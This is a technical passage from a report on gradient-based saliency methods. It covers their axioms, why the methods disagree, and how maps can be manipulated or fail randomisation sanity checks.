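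These properties still don't single out one method. Any route from baseline to input gives a complete set of scores, but different routes can give different scores. For $x_1 x_2$, we can go from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$ by first moving $x_1$ to 2 and then moving $x_2$ to 3. The output stays at zero during the first move, so $x_2$ gets all 6 points. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets them all. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing, the study of how to divide a project's cost among its users, shows that such path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms. The first, linearity, requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their scores. The second requires a score of zero for any feature the function doesn't depend on.

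*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* chooses among paths by adding a symmetry axiom, which requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this, but averaging over several paths can also satisfy every axiom, and the result can differ. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the path. Switching the features from baseline to input one at a time, and averaging over the two possible orders, gives each feature half the credit. The paper calls preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

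Completeness also constrains only the sum of the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some common questions about a model's behaviour.

Practical evidence also supports Integrated Gradients, independently of the axioms. When researchers applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The scores led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture, which they confirmed by reading it. The network didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so it couldn't tell those atoms apart.

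### The baseline

The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. The scores $(3, 3)$ and $(2, 3)$ for $x_1 x_2$ are both complete and correct relative to their own baselines. Saturation can also recur, as in the first example, where a baseline of 1.5 gives a score of 0 because the output there is already 1.

The original advice is to choose a baseline where the model's output is near zero and the input carries no signal. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and a map computed from that baseline would contain traces of the microscope. A black image meets both conditions for many image networks, but so does an image of random noise. For text, the researchers used an embedding of all zeros, which matches no real token. They argue that it works because training tends to give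 unimportant words small embeddings.

With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so in a photograph of a black cat, the cat's blackest fur scores zero too. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. The baseline determines what the scores explain. For a refused loan, scores measured against the average applicant explain why this applicant did worse than average, while scores measured against a typical approved applicant explain the gap to approval. The choice depends on what the user wants to know and can't be determined from the model.

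### SmoothGrad

Gradients of deep networks fluctuate a lot between nearby inputs, since training rewards correct outputs and not smooth slopes. The resulting maps look like static. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the maps:

$$a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies. According to *Saliency Maps*, the inventors suggested 50 copies and a noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values.

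Averaging slopes is the same as taking the slope of an average. Once we have drawn the noise vectors,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \nabla f(x + g_n) = \nabla \left[ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} f(x + g_n) \right]$$

Signed SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of another model, which returns the original model's average output over the noisy copies. With more copies, this averaged model approaches the original model smoothed over a region of size $\sigma$. For a continuous model such as a ReLU network, the averaged gradients also approach the smoothed model's gradient. They don't for a decision tree, because the gradient at each noisy copy is zero and so the average is zero, even though the fully smoothed tree has slopes.

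Many people average absolute slopes instead, but the equation above doesn't hold for that average. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$. The second feature can shift the output by at most 0.01 in either direction, yet the gradient at $(0, 0)$ is $(1, 10)$. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the sine term's positive and negative slopes cancel, and signed SmoothGrad approaches $(1, 0)$, which describes the model well at that scale. The average of the absolute slopes is about $(1, 6.4)$. This ranks the second feature first, so it keeps the fluctuation that averaging was supposed to remove. Taking the absolute value after averaging does less harm, because it only hides the sign.

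SmoothGrad does little about saturation at the recommended noise levels. If $x$ ranges from 0 to 2 in the first example, noise at 20% of that range has $\sigma = 0.4$. At $x = 2$, only about 0.6% of noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.006. For $x_1 x_2$, the noise averages out and the scores remain $(3, 2)$.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself, again to get cleaner pictures. The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at any ReLU that received a negative number on the way forward. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal coming back is negative. If $z$ is the number the ReLU received and $R$ is the signal arriving from later in the network, the signal it passes on is

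$$R \cdot \mathbb{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R > 0]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An older method called DeconvNet uses only the second condition.

In the two-unit network at $(3, 1)$, the backward signals reaching the two ReLUs are 2 and $-1$. Guided backpropagation drops the $-1$ and returns $(2, 2)$. The true gradient is $(1, 3)$, so $(2, 2)$ gives the wrong slopes. It isn't a set of contributions either, because the calculation uses no baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a worse case, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. When $x_1$ is above 1, the network's output falls steadily as $x_2$ rises from 0 to $x_1 - 1$, but guided backpropagation always scores $x_2$ as zero because the signal returning to $x_2$ is never positive.

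The rule does nothing in a model without ReLUs. Its maps are often sharp, but replacing the network's trained weights with random ones can leave them largely unchanged.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. It is designed for convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, showing where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and computes a weight for each map by averaging the slopes of the class logit $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

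$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Software stretches the result over the original image. If the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a 32 by 32 pixel square, so the map can mark a dog's head but not its whiskers. Users accept this coarseness because they want to know which region matters. They also choose the layer and choose to apply the final ReLU, which hides evidence against the class.

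Bau notes that Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification, and that the slopes are averaged because doing so works in practice. Averaging can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose a feature map has four cells and only the top-left one is active, with a value of 4. The slope there is $-1$, and the slopes at the three inactive cells are 1. The average is 0.5, so the top-left cell gets a score of 2, even though raising its activation would lower the class's logit. This can't happen in networks that average each final feature map and then take a weighted sum of the averages, because every cell of a map has the same slope.

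### LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT replace the slopes in the backward pass with rules of their own. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the input. Its common ε-rule gives unit $i$ the score

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + b_j + \varepsilon s_j} \, R_j$$

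where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant term, and $s_j$ is the sign of the rest of the denominator. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by something close to zero.

In the two-unit network at $(3, 1)$, the output of 6 is $8 - 2$, so $h_1$ receives 8 and $h_2$ receives $-2$. The 8 divides between the inputs in the ratio 3 to 1, giving 6 and 2. The $-2$ is $-(3 - 1)$, so it divides into $-3$ and $1$. The totals are $(3, 3)$, the same as gradient × input gave. Sarpong and Commey report that the two methods coincide on ReLU networks without constant terms, although their procedures look quite different.

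DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline, like Integrated Gradients, but in a single step. For each nonlinear function $\phi$ in the network, its "Rescale" rule replaces the slope with the average slope between the baseline value $z'$ and the actual value $z$:

$$m = \frac{\phi(z) - \phi(z')}{z - z'}$$

The backward pass combines these numbers as if they were ordinary slopes, and the final step multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$. In the saturated example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to $-1$ and its output from 1 to 0, so $m = 0.5$. The score is 1, the same as for Integrated Gradients, but computing it takes one backward pass instead of dozens.

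The price is implementation invariance. The chain rule holds for slopes but in general not for these averages, so the result depends on how the network arranges its operations. Two networks from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* return the same output for every input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

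At $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the Rescale rule gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network and $(2, -1)$ for the second. LRP also gives the two networks different scores. Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. SmoothGrad satisfies the axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

How much this matters depends on the user. A loan applicant wants to know how the output depends on the inputs, so she should get the same explanation from two models that compute the same function. A researcher studying how one particular network computes its answer might accept scores that depend on its internal structure, but would then have to show that the scores describe that structure correctly.

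Both methods also need a rule for every kind of operation. The rules above handle weighted sums and functions of one number, so they don't cover $x_1 x_2$ or the attention layers of a language model, which multiply computed values together. These products need a specially designed rule, while the gradient needs only the ordinary derivative of a product. The table applies each method to the two examples, with a baseline of zero where the method needs one.

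| Method | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at 2 | $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | (3, 2) | any differentiable model |
| Gradient × input | 0 | (6, 6) | any differentiable model |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | (3, 3) | any differentiable model; complete only without jumps |
| SmoothGrad, signed | almost 0 | (3, 2) | any differentiable model |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | (3, 2), as there is no ReLU | networks with ReLUs |
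| Grad-CAM | not defined | not defined | networks with convolutional feature maps |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0 | needs another rule | networks with a rule for every layer |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 | needs another rule | networks with a rule for every layer |

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how common such differences are in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. All but one thought the raw scores weren't comparable between methods.

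The team then compared six methods on tables, text and images. Plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad use gradients, while LIME and KernelSHAP don't need them. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates each feature's average effect when added to different combinations of the other features.

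One of the tables was COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. The models predicted whether a commercial tool had rated each defendant high-risk. For the neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but both methods in one pair disagreed strongly with both in the other.

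Disagreement was worse for text. On news sentences, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP. The two image figures aren't directly comparable, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored segments of the image and the gradient methods scored single pixels. Two pixel-level maps could highlight the same dog and still rank its thousands of pixels in unrelated orders.

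Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked them to choose between them. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was one of the two options, and gradient × input 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better. People who choose by intuition pick the more plausible explanation, so in the X-ray example they would favour the misleading heatmap of the lungs over a correct one of the watermark.

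The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of participants either used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements in their own work. That is 12 of the 14 people who had met the problem and described what they did. Two of the 14 mentioned measuring how well an explanation fits the model. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but the answers suggest that the field had no accepted procedure. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) still treats disagreement between explanation methods as common, and presents an interface that displays several explanations side by side so that experts can examine the conflicts. Its model is a random forest, so the comparison includes no gradient methods.

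### One approximation, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason for the pattern. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$, usually linear, that imitates the complicated model $f$ around an input $x_0$. To build one, the user picks a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, meaning a way of generating altered inputs, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on them. The explanation is the best imitation:

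$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of allowed simple models and $\xi$ is the random alteration. For the four gradient methods, the loss is the squared difference between the slopes of $f$ and those of $g$. A linear $g$ has constant slopes, and the constant with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so the slopes of the best $g$ are the average slopes of $f$ over the neighbourhood.

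That average is SmoothGrad when the neighbourhood is Gaussian noise around the input, and it becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, the neighbourhood is copies of the input scaled to between 0 and 100% of its size. For gradient × input, it is copies scaled to very close to 100%. These two pairs, SmoothGrad with the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients with gradient × input, are the ones that agreed in the COMPAS experiment. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which covers up one feature at a time, also fit the scheme, with neighbourhoods that switch whole features on and off. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit it.

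Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any of the simple models has over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This is because the explanation is itself one of the simple models, so it must err by at least that much on some input, and its worst error is at least that large in any neighbourhood containing that input.

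The saturated function illustrates this. Take the error to be the gap between the function and a straight line for $x$ from 0 to 2. The line given by the gradient at $x = 2$ is flat at height 1, so it matches the function exactly from 1 to 2 but is off by 1 at 0. The line with the average slope, $0.5x$, is exact at both ends and off by 0.5 in the middle. Even the best possible line, $0.5x + 0.25$, is off by 0.25 in three places.

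The theorem rules out a method that is best for every purpose, but it is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. It also doesn't make all methods equal once someone has specified a neighbourhood and a loss, because the best explanation is then the one that minimises the loss.

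Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as economic and health statistics. For 100 test cases, they altered the features each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as a better result. When they replaced the features with zero, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did best, along with LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. When they added Gaussian noise instead, plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The model and the explanations were the same in both tests, so which methods did best depended largely on how the features were altered.

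The paper also recommends choosing a method that recovers the model's weights when the model is linear. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad do this. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input don't, because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so the paper suggests leaving out the multiplication. But Integrated Gradients then no longer satisfies the completeness axiom. For $2x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 5)$, the recommendation favours the slopes, $(2, -1)$, while completeness requires the contributions, $(2, -5)$. The recommendation is sound for someone who wants to know how the output responds to changes, but it assumes that everyone wants to know this.

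### When disagreement is not an error

Both $(2, -1)$ and $(2, -5)$ are right, but they disagree by the data scientists' standards. Better methods would not remove this kind of disagreement. At least some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured must be of this kind, since they found it even for logistic regression, whose logit is linear in the features.

Other disagreements involve a mistake. Integrated Gradients with five points gives 0.8 in the saturated example, where the exact answer is 1, and more points will fix that. Guided backpropagation's $(2, 2)$ and the gradient's $(1, 3)$ can't both be the slopes of the two-unit network. To tell whether a disagreement involves a mistake, a user has to write down what each score means, including its baseline or noise level. If the two maps were supposed to measure the same quantity, at least one is wrong.

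Agreement between maps also needs careful interpretation. *Saliency Maps* advises readers to validate an explanation with several methods, but LRP and gradient × input are the same calculation on a ReLU network without constant terms, so they will always agree there and the second map adds no evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models in a way that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This may give users more consistent maps, but methods that agree because of this training are no longer independent checks on each other.

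## How maps and model behaviour can come apart

Comparing two attribution methods shows only whether they agree with each other. A more direct check is to apply one method before and after changing the input or the model, and see whether the map changes when the predictions do. Researchers have found that some maps change completely while the predictions stay the same, and that others hardly change when the model's weights are replaced with random numbers.

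### Almost the same output, very different slopes

Take the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(10000x)$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(10000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, because a sine stays between −1 and 1. Its slope is $1 + 100\cos(10000x)$, which ranges from −99 to 101. The slope is 101 at $x = 0$ and −99 at $x = \pi/10000 \approx 0.000314$, although the output rises by only about 0.000314 between them. The plain gradient is therefore strongly positive at one input and strongly negative at the other, even though any user would treat the two inputs as the same.

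Both slopes are correct. A step of one millionth from $x = 0$ raises the output by about 101 millionths. But a step of 0.1 from any starting point raises it by between 0.08 and 0.12, and the slope at that point doesn't predict this increase.

SmoothGrad helps here only in principle. With noise of $\sigma = 0.001$, the true average slope is 1 to many decimal places, but the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 71. An average over the customary 50 copies is therefore typically off by about 10, and reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take half a million copies. Proofs about what gradients reveal often assume a limit on how fast the slope can change, which would rule this function out.

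### Adding the same number to every logit

A classifier's logits can change without changing its probabilities. The earlier logits of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" gave "dog" a probability of 73%. Logits of 7 and 6 give the same probability, because the extra 5 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. This matters for saliency maps because, as Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret pointed out in 2021, the added number can depend on the input. Adding any function $h(x)$ to all the logits therefore leaves every probability and decision unchanged.

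Suppose the dog logit is $x_1$ and the cat logit is 0. The gradient of the dog logit is $(1, 0)$. Adding $100x_2$ to both logits changes this gradient to $(1, 100)$, so $x_2$ now seems to matter most, but the softmax probabilities stay the same. Training normally minimises an error that depends only on these probabilities, so the data don't determine the part that the logits share.

The usual reply is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability instead:

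$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Adding $h$ to every logit adds $\nabla h$ to the first term. It also adds $\nabla h$ to the sum, because the probabilities total 1, so the two additions cancel. In the example, both versions of the model give $(1-p, 0)$, where $p$ is the probability of "dog". Adding $h$ also leaves the difference between two logits unchanged, because $h$ cancels there too.

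The reply works, but the map then also counts evidence against the other classes, as any map for a probability does. Simonyan and colleagues' maps, like many later ones, use a single logit. Such a map describes the logit correctly but may not describe anything that affects the decision.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that differ only in how they encode the image. The first network reads pixel brightness from 0 to 1. The second reads the same images after the researchers have added a constant $m$ to them. To cancel the shift, they changed the constant term of each unit in the first layer:

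$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

Every unit then receives the same number as before, so the two networks, which have the same weights, give the same output for every image. The researchers argue that a reliable method should give both networks the same map, a property they call input invariance.

The test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each that classified 98.3% of images correctly. The shift was −1, so brightness ran from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient × input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps, because they measure each feature from zero and the shift changes what zero stands for, as switching from Celsius to kelvin did earlier. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it was applied to did.

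Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was a black image in each encoding. The maps no longer matched when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the input by a checkerboard image instead of a single number. The checkerboard appeared in the maps for every baseline they tried. For gradient × input, one can choose the shift so that a particular image gets any desired map, such as the hand-drawn cat the researchers used. Pixel $i$ needs a shift of $s_i/g_i - x_i$, where $s_i$ is the desired score, $g_i$ is the slope and $x_i$ is the pixel's original value, as long as the slope isn't zero.

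The evidence consists of a few heatmaps, but the algebra shows that the effect is general. It is less clear whether this counts against Integrated Gradients. An image of zeros is white in the second encoding, so the two maps measured different things, one the contributions relative to a black image and the other the contributions relative to a white one. Moving the baseline by the same $m$ as the data would make the maps identical again, even when $m$ is a checkerboard. In practice, the danger is that people leave the baseline at the software's default of zero without checking what image that is.

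### Small changes to the image

More worryingly, a saliency map can be manipulated without changing the model. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to an image that a person wouldn't notice and that would alter the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same. They limited how much any pixel's value could change and took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the original map and the new one.

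They measured that difference in three ways, each giving a different attack. The first lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. The second moved the map's centre of mass, roughly where a viewer would look first. The third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. As a control, they also randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by the maximum amount.

The main test used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and a small image network called SqueezeNet. All three methods attacked (plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) gave very different maps for images that looked unchanged. In the printed examples, pixel values changed by at most 8, which is about 3% if brightness runs from 0 to 255.

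Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the function. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so a small change can move an input near a crease onto a piece with a different gradient. The two-unit network from earlier in the report has one crease, where $x_1 = x_2$. Moving the input from $(2.01, 2)$ to $(2, 2.01)$ changes the output only from 8.01 to 8.02, but changes the gradient from $(1, 3)$ to $(2, 2)$.

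The attack only had to preserve the label, so the network's confidence could have moved along with the map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, closed this gap. They also aimed for a specific map instead of just a different one. Given an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, they used gradient descent to find an altered image that minimises

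$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map $h$ towards the target, and the second keeps the network's whole output $g$ unchanged. A ReLU network's slopes are constant between creases, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. The researchers replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search and then tested the result on the original network.

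"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" (Dombrowski et al., 2019) tested six saliency methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For each method, the researchers took 100 random pairs of ImageNet images and altered one image in each pair until its map looked like the other's. A photograph of a dog, for example, ended up with the map of a cat. The network's classification never changed, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. The six methods included Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, so the weakness isn't specific to the plain gradient. Three other network designs gave comparable results. In the paper's best-known example, the map of a slightly altered photograph spells out that the explanation was manipulated.

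These are worst cases found by deliberate search, which requires access to the weights. They don't show how much maps vary between two ordinary photographs of the same dog. But they matter to anyone who relies on a map of an input that someone else supplied, such as an insurer checking a claim.

### Curvature, and smoothing as a remedy

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute changes in the gradient that leave the output unchanged to curvature. With two inputs, the points that share one output value form a contour line, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving the input along a curved contour therefore turns the gradient without changing the output. On a circular contour of radius $r$, moving a distance $d$ turns the gradient by $d/r$ radians. If $r$ is 0.01, moving about 0.0314 reverses it.

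The curvature of a circle is $1/r$. For networks the researchers prove a general version:

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are inputs with the same output, $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between them along the contour, $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the weights. The number $\beta$ belongs to softplus, the smooth stand-in for ReLU:

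$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$$

With a large $\beta$, softplus is almost identical to ReLU, which bends sharply at zero, while a smaller $\beta$ makes the bend more gradual. Because a smaller $\beta$ also gives a smaller bound, the proposed remedy is to replace every ReLU with softplus at a $\beta$ of about 1 when computing the map. The model's predictions still come from the original network.

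In the paper's tests, the smoothing restored something close to the original map for the manipulated images. An attacker who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed map got less close to the target. SmoothGrad protected the maps about equally well, but it needs 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one. The paper proves that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network under a particular kind of noise, which helps explain their similar results.

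The drawback is that the smoothed map is the gradient of a different network. At $\beta = 1$, softplus turns an input of 0 into 0.69, where ReLU returns 0, and such differences can add up over many layers. The researchers also noticed that, as $\beta$ falls, gradient maps start to resemble those of LRP and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is stable for a bad reason, as the randomisation tests below show, and some of the smoothed map's extra robustness could have the same cause.

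### Models that agree on the data

Two models can also make the same predictions and get different maps. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, $x_1 = x_2$, as with a height recorded twice. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ then agree on every case, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. So does every model of the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

since the bracket is zero on the data. Its gradient is $(1 + c, -c)$. With $c = 99$ that is $(100, -99)$.

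*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that if the data lie on a surface within the space of possible inputs, one can freely change a model's gradients perpendicular to that surface without changing its outputs on it. A lender could therefore, in principle, retrain a model that relies on a forbidden feature so that its saliency maps highlight other features while its decisions on real applicants stay the same.

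The lender can't change the slope along the data. In the example, the two entries of the gradient always add up to 1, so projecting the gradient onto the direction in which the data vary gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every $c$, which is reasonable for two copies of one measurement. For photographs, nobody knows exactly the surface on which the data lie, so someone would have to estimate it.

Two models can make the same prediction and have different maps, even when nobody intends to mislead. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared tree-based, linear and neural models on 24 datasets, in cases where two models predicted the same label. It used SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, because trees have no useful gradients. The two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings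 are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.) In one example, SHAP attributed a defendant's high risk score mainly to prior convictions for a tree model and mainly to age for logistic regression.

Models of the same type agreed much better. Their correlation was 1.000 when the researcher removed the random variation in training, though models of one type trained on the same data can hardly differ without that variation. The argument about interactions is more useful. If the outcome depends on the product of education and experience, a tree model can learn the product, but a linear model can't, even with more data.

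Agreement on a yes-or-no label is weak evidence that two models compute the same thing. The tree and the linear model are different functions, so faithful maps of them should differ. It would be a mistake to read either map as the reason for the outcome in the world, or to assume that an audit of one model covers its replacement. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) similarly suggests that explanations computed under different rules for measuring the distance between data points may not be interchangeable, even where the classifiers perform about equally well.

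If two models return the same output for every possible input, not just for the data, their input gradients are identical. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that their gradients with respect to the weights can still differ. For example, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ equals $6x$ both when $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$ and when $w_1 = 20$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. The slope with respect to $x$ is 6 in both cases, but the slope with respect to $w_1$ is $3x$ in the first and $0.3x$ in the second.

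Engineers use weight gradients to decide which parts of a network to delete. Kim rewrote a text classifier without changing its predictions, then used the gradients to choose which 22 attention heads to remove from each version. Attention heads are the units that route information between tokens. Four of the 22 choices differed between the versions. After the removal, one version had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about what guessing would give.

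Saliency methods that read the inside of a network can be sensitive to rewriting too. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, turn this into a tool. They split a trained ReLU network into two streams with no negative weights, whose difference equals the original output. The trick is the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

At $a = 1$, $b = 3$ the left side is flat, so its gradient is zero. On the right, each of the two streams has a slope of 1 with respect to $b$, and these slopes cancel only when one stream is subtracted from the other. A method applied to only one stream therefore picks up information that the original network's gradient doesn't show.

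They adapted LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, to one of the streams. At the same layer of VGG-16, the map's highest-scoring point fell on the object in 84% of test images, compared with 80% for ordinary LayerCAM. The adapted method differs in other ways, such as keeping negative scores, so rewriting the network may not, by itself, explain the improvement. Either way, the map now depends on how someone chose to write the network.

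### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The opposite failure is a map that stays the same when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests to detect it. In the first, they computed a map, replaced the trained weights with random ones, and computed the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't show what the trained network learned.

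"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of trained networks in two ways. The cascading version started at the output and randomised one layer after another down to the input. The other version randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest intact. The largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which was randomised in 17 stages. The paper also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

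In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. A method that produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't be showing how images relate to labels.

Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and the choice matters. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

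- the rank correlation of the scores
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in each map

The maps $(3, -2, 1)$ and $(-3, 2, -1)$ have a rank correlation of −1, but their absolute values have a correlation of 1. Heatmaps of their absolute values are identical.

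The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed at any stage of the weight test on any network. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. On the network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

For Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the signed values of the new and original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute values stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several stages of randomization.

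A short calculation explains the split. If 80% of the pixels in an image of a digit are black and stored as 0, gradient × input gives them a score of 0 whatever the network does. Replacing the gradient with two independent samples of noise produces two maps that agree on those pixels and are unrelated on the rest. The rank correlation of their absolute values is 0.98, but the signed correlation is zero because the signs are random. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test, multiplying an image by random vectors, and found that the image dominated the result.

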